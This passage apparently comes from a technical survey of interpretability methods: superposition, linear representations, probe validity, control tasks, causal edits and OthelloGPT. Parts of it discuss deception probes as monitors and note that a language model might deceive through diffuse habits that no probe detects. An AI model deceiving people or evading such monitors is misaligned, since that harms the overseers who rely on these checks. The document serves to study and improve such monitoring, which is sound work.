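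They demonstrated this with tiny networks that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a value of 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the reading of each of the other two. The networks' final step, a ReLU, sets negative readings to zero, which removes the larger errors. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

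Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions superposition requires. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are present at once, each with a value between −1 and 1. If any recovery method is allowed, including slow non-linear ones, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. This is a classical result from compressed sensing. If a linear probe has to recover each feature with an error below ε, about k² log m dimensions are enough, up to a factor that depends on ε, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

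The argument that k² log m is enough is short:

1. Give every feature a vector of length 1, use the same vector for reading and writing, and make sure that no two vectors have a dot product larger than μ in either direction.
2. Reading a feature then returns its true amount plus an error of at most μ for each other feature that is present, or kμ in total. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε.
3. To find such vectors, fill them with random entries of +1/√d and −1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The chance that a given pair has too large a dot product is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2), and there are about m²/2 pairs. A suitable set therefore exists once d reaches 4 ln(m)/μ², which is 4k² ln(m)/ε².

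A probe can tell a fully present feature from an absent one if its error is below 0.5. For a million features with four present at once, the formula gives about 3,500 dimensions, which would fit in the largest Gemma 3 model. Increasing the total to a trillion features only doubles this number, but increasing the number present at once from four to eight quadruples it, to about 14,100. A passage of text probably involves more than four features at a time, so the formula would give a larger number for real text. However, it assumes the worst case, in which all the errors add up, and in practice many would cancel.

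This result supports the units view by showing that there is enough room for a vast number of linearly readable features. But Garg and colleagues also show that storing features along directions doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read them, although Elhage and colleagues write as if it does. A model could store features too densely for any linear probe to read, while a non-linear method could still recover them. Adding a constant and a non-linear step to the end of the probe barely changes the limit. The theorems concern only what is possible, so they don't establish that trained models arrange their features this way.

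### One geometry for reading and steering

If directions are the model's own units, we might expect one direction to serve for both reading and steering. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, try to make this precise. They start from counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", which differ in only one concept. They then ask how three ideas are related: that the differences within such pairs all point the same way, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it.

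At a model's final layer, part of the answer is simple algebra. Because a token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's vector, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are

activation · (vector for "queen" − vector for "king"),

so the difference between the two token vectors is an exact probe for the model's preference between those words. To steer, one needs a vector that changes this preference without affecting others, such as the preference for French words over English ones. Suppose the difference for gender is (1, 0) and the difference for language is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds for "queen" by 1, but also raises those for French by 0.6. Adding (1, −0.75) raises the log-odds for "queen" by 1 and leaves the language alone. Reading and steering again need different vectors.

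However, other coordinates are possible. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying every token vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation by the transpose of A's inverse, leaves all the model's output probabilities unchanged. In the example, if A has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the gender vector stays at (1, 0) and the language vector moves to (0, 1). The matching transformation of the activations turns the steering vector (1, −0.75) into (1, 0), so in the new coordinates the same vector both measures gender and steers it.

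Park and colleagues call the dot product in such coordinates the causal inner product. They want it to make any two concepts that can vary independently, which they call "causally separable", perpendicular. Gender and language qualify, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". Nobody can list all such concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate A by whitening, a transformation that gives the token vectors of the whole vocabulary equal variance in every direction. In Meta's Llama 2, unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under this inner product.

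That finding is weaker evidence than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such orthogonality is trivial in high-dimensional spaces and appears even where it shouldn't. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in magnitude. Activations in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 have 4,096 entries, so the typical cosine is 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of random pairs are within 1.8 degrees of perpendicular. Lee and colleagues add that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts aren't causally separable.

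Park and colleagues later extended the theory to hierarchies, such as mammals within animals. They found that the step from the "animal" vector to the "mammal" vector is nearly perpendicular to the "animal" vector itself, and that this isn't so when a random vector r takes the place of "animal". Lee and colleagues object to the comparison. For a random r,

(mammal − r) · r = mammal · r − r · r.

The first term is close to zero and the second can't be close to zero, so the comparison had to give this result whatever the model had learned.

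These objections undermine the evidence that this particular geometry is the model's own, but not the algebra that unites reading and steering. Lee and colleagues also point out that the derivation covers only the final layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Nobody has explained this mismatch. Counterfactual pairs also require a concept with an opposite, which "the Golden Gate Bridge" doesn't have.

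*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. If all the coordinate systems that A can produce are equally good, then whether two distinct directions are perpendicular isn't a fact about the model, because any two distinct directions can be made perpendicular by some choice of A. Whether a linear probe can read a concept doesn't depend on the choice of A.

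### The instrument view

A researcher can use a direction without deciding whether the model has it as a unit. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if its insights about a model guide decisions that people wouldn't otherwise have made and that serve some purpose other than interpretability. Work is more actionable when it specifies the action more precisely and better tests whether the action helps.

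On this scale, the claim that a deception probe's direction "could inform safety research" is vague and untested, whereas "Send every response that scores above 2 to a human reviewer" is a precise proposal. To validate the proposal, one would measure how many deceptive responses the reviewers catch and compare the result with that of a cheaper method, such as asking another language model. Orgad and colleagues include this comparison in a checklist of whether a method beats standard baselines like prompting and fine-tuning, works across different settings, and leaves the model's other abilities intact. Many methods fall short. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently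 actionable.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the Google DeepMind team that made sparse autoencoders a lower priority also gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer models. The team turned instead to proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a safety goal. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, steering and probing, and designing new ones only after these have failed. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), gives the example of Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which simple steering did better than more complex methods.

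On this view, partial knowledge is valuable. The podcast host Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarizes the hope as identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. A probe whose direction is only loosely related to the model's units can still contribute, provided it catches some failures that the other methods miss.

Someone who holds the instrument view can still care how models work. Orgad and colleagues argue that practical success is evidence that a finding reflects the model's behaviour and isn't an artefact of the analysis. They also doubt that black-box tests alone could ever establish that a model has no deceptive capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists pragmatic interpretability and the "ambitious" search for complete understanding as separate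 research orientations, though a single researcher could pursue both.

A critic commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that demanding early results filters out the most important work. The critic asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. The DeepMind team allows research driven by curiosity, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task to check the results.

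A more serious problem for stress testing is that results can validate a tool only when someone can check them independently. Suppose a probe catches 95% of the lies in a test set. Researchers can measure this because they know which answers were lies. But the probe is meant to catch lies that nobody knows about, and the test result is relevant to those only if the model represents both kinds of lie similarly, which is a claim about the model's internals. Proxy tasks face the same difficulty, and Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

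### The data view

People who hold the data view distinguish features of the activations, which are directions that summarise a collection of activations well, from features of the model, which are the directions its later computations depend on. Most methods for finding directions use only the activations at one layer, perhaps with some labels, so they don't guarantee that the model's later computations depend on the directions they find.

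Activations reflect patterns in the input, including patterns that the model never uses. For example, a network might receive two numbers, x and y, and process them separately. If y equals x² throughout the analyst's data, the activations will lie along a curve, and a method that looks for structure will find it. But the curve comes from the data, and the network would process a point off the curve in the same way.

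Even when the model does use a curve, an analyst may divide it differently than the model does. Suppose a model represents numbers from 0 to 1,000 as positions along a curve in a ten-dimensional part of its activation space. A sparse autoencoder with 500 latents might divide the curve into 500 segments, each two units long. The model's later layers might instead respond to 100 directions, with 50 for the numbers below 50 and 50 for everything above, because small numbers matter more for predicting text. An analyst could correctly label one of the latents "numbers from 612 to 614", although the model makes no such distinction. To find this out, the analyst would have to look at how the later layers use the activations, not just at the activations themselves.

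Sparsity can also lead to the wrong division. Suppose a model is shown red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. A dictionary with the entries "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" needs two active entries to describe each object. A dictionary with the entries "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle" needs only one, so a method that rewards sparsity will favour it.

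Labelled data doesn't solve this problem. Let the red and square features each have a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent, and consider the linear probe

score = red + square − 1.5.

The analyst asked for a "red square" direction and got one that gives a red square a score of 0.5 and every other object −0.5 or less. It detects red squares perfectly, but it combines two features that the model uses separately.

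Intermediate steps in a computation can create more directions without a meaning of their own. A layer might use ten neurons to approximate x², and the next layer might read only one weighted sum of their outputs. That sum is one direction in a ten-dimensional space. The other nine dimensions also vary with x, so they may look interesting to an analyst, but the next layer does not use them.

The earlier calculations with "cat" and "happy" give a milder version of the same argument, because the best reading direction changed with the noise in the texts even though the model's storage vectors stayed fixed.

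Some concepts may also have no direction at all. A chess program might prefer a move because most of the thousands of continuations it simulated ended well, but no single internal variable represents that reason. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit. A bacterium can pursue survival effectively through many separate reactions, none of which represents survival. Similarly, a language model might deceive people through many small habits, with no direction for deception that a probe could find or a researcher could remove.

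One of the two main replies from defenders of directions is to test by intervention. If changing the direction changes the model's output in the expected way, then the direction isn't just a pattern in the data. This is good evidence that the direction has some effect, but weaker evidence that it is the right one. A vector 30 degrees away from the model's own direction still has 87% of its length along that direction (cos 30° ≈ 0.87), and will often produce the same change with some side effects. To tell the two apart, one would need to know what the correct change looks like.

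The other reply is that analysts don't need the model's exact units. Knowing that a model represents red squares is useful even if the model does so by combining "red" and "square". This is fair when the aim is to understand or monitor familiar inputs, but it helps less with inputs where using the analyst's units would lead to different answers than using the model's.

People who hold the data view don't usually conclude that directions are useless. They suggest using more of the model to find them, for example by including the gradients of later outputs, analysing several layers together, or decomposing the weights. None of these methods has solved the problem so far.

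### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Part of the dispute comes from the phrase "networks represent features as directions", which doesn't specify how many features. Lee and colleagues use a distinction from a 2024 essay:

- **Strong hypothesis:** all the features that networks use are linear directions.
- **Weak hypothesis:** some of the features that networks use are linear directions.

One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong hypothesis. Lee and colleagues report several, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Elhage and colleagues expected linearity to be "widespread", a position between the weak and strong hypotheses.

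Some researchers hope to make models safe by listing every feature and checking that none is dangerous. This requires the strong hypothesis, and it also requires each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. The second assumption is doubtful even in simple cases. For example, it is unclear whether "greyhound" should be a separate feature or a variation of "dog". A direction might also represent something like a counter in a loop, which makes sense only to someone who understands the rest of the computation. A stress test that looks for one example of bad behaviour requires much less, because it can succeed if the relevant feature is a direction, even if other features are not.

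The weak hypothesis, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. It claims only that some features are directions, so one convincing example confirms it and a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. It also doesn't predict whether the next concept a researcher probes will be a direction. Two studies may mean different things by the same concept. Lee and colleagues compare one study of gender that looks at pairs like "king" and "queen" with another that looks at bias in sentences about nurses. Results for one model may also not hold for newer models.

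Failed tests are inconclusive too, because a researcher can always redescribe the feature. Lee and colleagues give an example from a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A researcher who stopped after the first probes would have reported a counterexample to the hypothesis.

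Lee and colleagues therefore propose replacing the general hypothesis with specific ones. Each hypothesis should specify the model, the layer and position, the feature, the data, a measure of error, and the largest acceptable error ε. The feature is linearly represented in that setting if there are weights W and a constant b for which the average error of W · h + b is at most ε. This claim can turn out to be false, and even if it is true, the model may not use the feature.

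### Where the views part

Evidence about specific models and concepts can show which view is the best guide in practice, but it can't settle what directions are in general. The three views lead to different expectations on six questions.

- **What does a high probe score show?** On the units view, it suggests that the analyst has found something the model represents as a unit. On the data view, it may show only that the activations retain a pattern from the input. Someone who wants a working detector may not need to choose between these explanations.
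- **Can one direction stand for one concept?** The strong hypothesis implies that it can, as long as the concept is one of the model's own features. People who treat directions as instruments are free to use several directions, or a non-linear probe, if that works better.
- **Does a probe keep its meaning on new data?** If a direction is one of the model's units, it should carry over to new topics and styles, and a failure means that the analyst picked the wrong direction. If the training examples largely determine the direction, failures should be common.
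- **Does steering along a direction make a valid stress test?** This is most plausible if steering changes a variable that the model uses and produces a state the model could reach by itself. Otherwise the bad behaviour might be a product of the intervention. The instrument view calls for checking the method on models with known flaws.
- **Can directions find and select training data?** Here results are easier to measure, because one can train a model on the selected data and compare it with a model trained on data from a simpler filter. The data view predicts that flaws in the examples behind the direction will reappear in the selection.
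- **How should one build the data a probe learns from?** On the units view, the examples only have to isolate a feature that already exists. On the data view, they largely decide what the probe detects, so the choice of examples matters more than the choice of method.

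## What a high probe score shows

A high score on held-out examples means that a probe can predict a concept's label from the model's activations. This can happen even if the model never computes whether the concept is present, because a flexible enough probe can do much of that computation itself. Even if the model does compute it, it may not use the result.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can learn on its own. They studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, choosing from 45 tags. A control task keeps the same sentences and tags, but it gives every distinct word a random tag and uses that tag wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always count as a preposition and "the" as an adverb. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word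 from its activation and memorise the tag. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raised its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, but its accuracy on the random tags rose to 92.8%, so selectivity fell to 4.5. A probe this flexible would do well on almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

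Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was about as accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) as on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input (96.3%), but its selectivity was much higher on the second layer (31.4, against 20.6). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe on the untrained network mostly recognised individual words. Words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe there must have relied more on something ELMo had learned from context.

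Their further claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task is too simple. In their own results, the same kind of linear probe got 75.7% on the control task with the untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the claim directly by running a control task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe's flexibility and how easily it can identify words from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that predicting random tags is a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that measures the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, such as the amount of training data. Control tasks remain in use, for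 example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

Control tasks with random labels are harder to apply to a deception probe. Words recur, so a probe that has memorised a word's random tag can use it again on held-out sentences. A whole response usually occurs only once, so if we gave each response a random label, held-out accuracy would be close to chance however flexible the probe was. A better control would assign random labels to something that recurs, such as the topic of the question, and measure how well the probe learns them.

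### Why a random network can pass

Restricting the probe to a weighted sum doesn't completely solve the problem, because a linear probe can also read a concept from the activations of a network with random weights (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026, *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*).

Suppose the network computes many random functions of its input, such as cosines with random frequencies. Many smooth quantities can be written as a weighted average over all possible functions of this kind. A network with d of them has a random sample, and a linear probe can approximate the full average with a weighted sum over that sample. As with any sample average, the error shrinks as the sample grows. For k concepts, suitable probe weights with a mean squared error of at most ε exist with probability at least 1 − δ once

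d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

Here K is an upper limit on the size of the random functions, and R measures how complicated the concepts are when built from them. 1,000 random functions are enough for one concept with K²R² = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1. This is fewer than the 1,152 entries in an activation of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

The theorem doesn't imply that a probe on a random network would detect lies. R may be modest for the position of an object in a picture, but it is probably enormous for "this answer is false". The theorem also shows only that good weights exist, and a researcher with 1,200 labelled examples may not find them. How well random features work at realistic sizes has to be measured, so a probe's score on a trained model needs to be compared with the score of a probe on the same architecture before training.

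### Reverse predictivity

Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of network from which linear probes can read concepts equally well. In one, which they call a linear world model, the concepts account for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, most of the variation is unrelated to the concepts. To tell the two apart, they predict the activations from the concepts, the reverse of what a probe does.

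Let z be the list of concept values for an input, such as the coordinates of an object, and let h be the activation. They fit a matrix W and a vector c so that Wz + c is as close to h as possible. Reverse predictivity is

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − c‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E is the average over inputs and h̄ is the average activation. The result is the share of the activations' variance that the concepts explain linearly. The ordinary "forward" R² is the share of the concepts' variance that a linear probe explains from the activations.

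For example, suppose an activation has three uncorrelated entries with variances of 1, 4 and 5, and the first entry is the concept's value. A probe can read the concept perfectly, so the forward score is 1. The concept explains 1 of the 10 units of total variance, so the reverse score is 0.1.

The reverse score has a ceiling. If none of the r concepts is redundant, their linear prediction of h can vary along at most r directions, so it can't explain more than the variance along the r directions in which activations vary most:

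C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d),

where the λs are the variances along the principal components, from largest to smallest. In the example, C₁ is 5/10, so the concept reaches 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of its ceiling.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with two concepts, the coordinates of a random point in a square. They passed each point through 256 fixed random cosines and then through a small non-linear network with up to 1,024 units per layer. One version of the network kept its random initial weights. They trained two others to output the coordinates through a linear readout, one with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and one without. At the largest size, all three had a forward score of 1.000. The reverse score was 0.9935 with weight decay and 0.7841 without it. For the random network, it levelled off near 0.2.

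They attribute the effect of weight decay to the large weights needed to read a coordinate from a direction with little variance. Because weight decay penalizes large weights, training moves the coordinates to directions with more variance. The two trained networks learned the task equally well but stored the answer very differently, and a probe's score does not reflect that difference.

A reverse score's share of its ceiling can mislead on its own. The random network's top two directions carried only about 25% of its variance, so even a reverse score near 0.2 is roughly 0.8 of its ceiling. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting this share alongside the raw score.

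### Six vision models

They then tested six pretrained vision transformers on cartoon scenes they had generated. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the concepts are their 12 position coordinates. The table compares each pretrained model with a randomly initialised copy, with results averaged over two drawing styles. DINOv3 and DINOv2 learned from images without labels, DeiT from labelled images, and CLIP from images with captions.

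| Model | Forward, pretrained / random | Reverse, pretrained / random | Share of ceiling, pretrained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 |
| DeiT base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 |
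| CLIP base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 |

A linear probe recovered 45–74% of the variance in the positions from the random networks, so a forward score in that range would not be evidence of learning. Pretraining raised the forward scores somewhat and the reverse scores about sixfold or more, but positions still explained at most about a quarter of the variance in the activations. Probes did slightly better on the larger DINOv3 models, even though positions explained a smaller share of the variance in those models' activations, perhaps because the larger models represent more things besides position.

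Kutluozen and colleagues also trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other. For one version of the DINOv3 base model's activations, the average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65, while the random copy's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. They see this as their strongest sign that pretraining produced directions for position that aren't tied to one style. The pattern doesn't hold for every model. CLIP's correlation across styles was 0.34, and its random copy's was 0.31.

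On photographs of celebrities, with 40 labelled attributes as the concepts, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28–0.36 of the ceiling, while their random copies reached 0.07–0.11. On some simpler test images, the random copies scored higher. With pictures of a single shape on a plain background, the DINOv3 base model had a reverse score of 0.09 and its random copy 0.61. Position and size account for much of the pixel variation in such pictures, so a network that merely preserves the pixels can get a high reverse score. The comparison also depended on how the researchers encoded concepts as numbers. In two of six combinations of model and benchmark, a different encoding changed which network scored higher.

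All the real models in these experiments are vision models. Kutluozen and colleagues expect the same measures to work on language models but haven't tested this. A researcher would also need to specify the set of concepts in advance, and it isn't obvious what that set should be for ordinary text.

A low reverse score shows only that the chosen concepts don't account for most of the variance. If a language model stores 1,000 independent features with equal variance, each explains only 0.1% of the total, although every one could be the kind of unit that the units view describes. We should therefore expect a low score for a single concept like deception in any model that represents many other things, and a direction with little variance can still have a large effect on the output. A low reverse score is a good reason not to infer from a probe's accuracy that a model is organised around a concept,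 but it can't show that the concept is unimportant to the model.

### Forming a representation and using it

None of these measures involves the model's output, so they cover only the path from input to activation, where the model forms a representation. Whether the model uses that representation depends on the path from activation to output. To show that the model uses it, Lee and colleagues require researchers to change the activation in a specified way and check that the output changes accordingly. If the change turns a singular subject into a plural one, the model should switch from "locks" to "lock" without starting to produce nonsense.

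Their demand that every claim name the model, layer, feature and evaluation data applies to claims about both formation and use. For example, one could claim that a linear probe on the last token at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 misjudges at most 5% of true and false statements about cities. A separate claim would be that Gemma relies on this information when it answers questions about cities.

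Beating chance by a statistically significant margin is a much weaker result. Lee and colleagues note that such significance tests only reject a particular assumption about what unstructured activations would look like, and that this assumption is hard to justify.

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks the information, either. In work that Lee and colleagues review, a linear map captured the relation between countries and their capitals but not between companies and their chief executives, though the models had learned both relations well. Relations tended to have linear structure when their two members often occurred together in the training data.

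### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers test for use in three main ways. They can remove the component of an activation along a direction, add a multiple of the direction, or replace the component with the one from another input. For a direction d of length 1, the swap is

h_new = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · d) d.

If d = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6 onto d, and (1, 0.5) has a projection of 1. Replacing the first activation's projection with the second's gives (2.04, −0.28) and leaves the component perpendicular to d unchanged. A more general version first rotates the activation and then swaps several coordinates at once.

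If removing the activation's component along the probe's direction changes the output, something along that direction affected it. If the output stays the same, the model may not use the concept, or it may have another copy of the information elsewhere in the activation. Removal can also leave the model in a state that no input would produce. For example, an English noun is either singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to an activation without grammatical number.

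Adding the direction tests whether later layers respond to it. A response doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction, especially if the added vector is so large that the result lies outside the usual range. Bhalla and colleagues used 210 open-ended prompts to measure how often increasing a feature, such as references to Paris, produced the intended text and how coherent that text remained. Success varied between features and models, and stronger changes often damaged coherence. They suspect that probes did worse than some other methods because they had learned spurious correlations. (Whether such steering can serve as a stress test of a model is a further question.)

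With a swap, the researcher doesn't have to choose a strength, because both amounts come from real inputs. If swapping in the component from a sentence about "the boys" makes the model produce a plural verb for "the boy", then the verb form depends on the amount along that direction, at least in those sentences. But the rest of the activation comes from the original sentence, so the combination may never arise from a real input.

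### How reliable the causal tests are

A causal test is informative only if the edit changes the target concept and leaves others alone. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well edits do this in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. In sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", they tried to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", in BERT's representation without affecting the number of "keys", the noun nearer the blank.

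Canby and colleagues judged each edit with separate validation probes trained on other sentences. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output for the subject comes to the intended one. When the aim is to make the subject plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. When the aim is to remove number, the ideal output is 0.5 for each option. An output of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.3 away from this, and the largest possible distance is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. A second score measures how little the output for "keys" changes. They call this score selectivity, a term also used for the difference between real and control accuracy, but the two measures are unrelated.

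The results are for BERT's final layer, with each method at its best setting. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it is low if either is low.

| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switches the value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches the value, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes the value, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
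| RLACE | removes the value, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what is left, and repeats. It did best after removing eight directions, but even then the validation probe gave one number (singular or plural) an average probability of about 0.83. AlterRep uses the same fitted probes to push the activation to the other side of their boundaries, and its completeness was perfect, so the directions can't explain the difference. Canby and colleagues think the problem is the idea of a noun without number. The validation probes weren't trained on such activations either, so INLP's low score may partly reflect how they behave on unfamiliar inputs.

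Critics had already found that removing a concept left some information about it behind and damaged related concepts, and some had used this to argue against causal tests in general. Canby and colleagues respond that the worst problems are specific to removal. Edits that switched a concept's value also changed BERT's behaviour more clearly than removal did. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but AlterRep, one of these edits, made it choose the wrong one almost every time at most settings. This test took place at the last step before the output, so it is weak evidence about how earlier layers use grammatical number.

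The best method also changed with depth. AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12, while non-linear edits were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and no method was reliable in every layer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that more powerful edits may change the target more completely but also cause more unintended changes, which makes it hard to tell whether the intended or unintended changes altered the model's behaviour.

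*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies similar scores to a more recent model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and to a very small one. Its method achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than three others, including AlterRep and FGSM, in all but one set of tests. But the scores come from validation probes, and an edit could score well on those without changing what the model's later layers use, so the effect on the output matters as well.

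Grammatical number is also an unusually easy case because it has two values, grammar determines the right verb, and Canby and colleagues had only one other property to keep unchanged. To run the same check on a deception direction, a researcher would need labels and a validation probe for every property that should stay the same, such as the topic, the tone, the model's confidence and its knowledge of the right answer. Without them, if removing the direction makes a model more honest, the cause could be a change in any of these properties.

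## Whether one direction can stand for one concept

Grammatical number has only two values, so a single direction can separate them. A concept like deception may cover several things that a model stores along different directions, or the model may not store it along a direction at all. A simpler reason a linear probe can fail is that its labels describe the wrong concept.

### The Othello board

The best-known example is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or a description of the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that non-linear probes could recover the state of each square from the model's activations, but that linear probes did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then changed the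 labels for each square from black, white or empty to "mine" (held by the player whose turn it is), "yours" or empty.

| Probe and labels | Accuracy, first layer probed | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear probes for colour were even worse than their accuracy suggests, and may have learned little more than which squares were occupied. Guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game gives 61.8% accuracy. Squares are empty about 46% of the time over a 60-move game, so a probe that correctly identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 73%.

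Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A piece is black when m × t = 1, so black pieces have (m, t) values of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white pieces have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each pair lies at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them, and a linear probe on m and t can't distinguish black from white. A non-linear probe can calculate |m + t|, which is 2 for every black piece and 0 for every white one.

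Nanda and colleagues tested whether the model uses the new directions by adding them to the activations at every layer, for example to turn one of the opponent's pieces into the current player's. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 test positions, these edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The more complicated edits from the earlier work, which relied on a non-linear probe, reduced it to 0.12. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also changed the labels to "mine" and "yours" and reported almost the same probe accuracies, between 90.8% and 99.5%.

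The model's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. Late in the game, the right moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model probably also uses a shortcut.

With hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are natural labels because the rules of Othello treat both players alike. For most concepts, nothing comparable suggests which labels to use. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that calculates gravity with a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron represents distance non-linearly but represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law, linearly.

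A probe for truth could fail in the same way as the probe for colour. Suppose a model separately stored whether its answer agrees with the user and whether the user is right. The answer is true if both hold or neither does, so the true answers would again sit at opposite corners of a square.

### Days on a circle

Some apparent exceptions to linearity remain even after relabeling. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that don't break down into separate one-dimensional parts. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, it found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. It also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

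One direction can't put a cycle in order. Place Monday at angle 0 on a circle of radius 1, and each later day 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees further round. The projections onto Monday's direction are then:

- Monday: 1
- Tuesday and Sunday: 0.62
- Wednesday and Saturday: −0.22
- Thursday and Friday: −0.90

Choosing another direction can break the ties, but the projections will still rise along one side of the circle and fall along the other. Rearranging the days wouldn't help either. If moving forward one day always added the same amount c to the projection, a week would add 7c. But a week leads back to the same day, so 7c = 0 and c = 0, which means every day would have the same projection. On a circle, moving forward one day is a rotation, which needs two coordinates.

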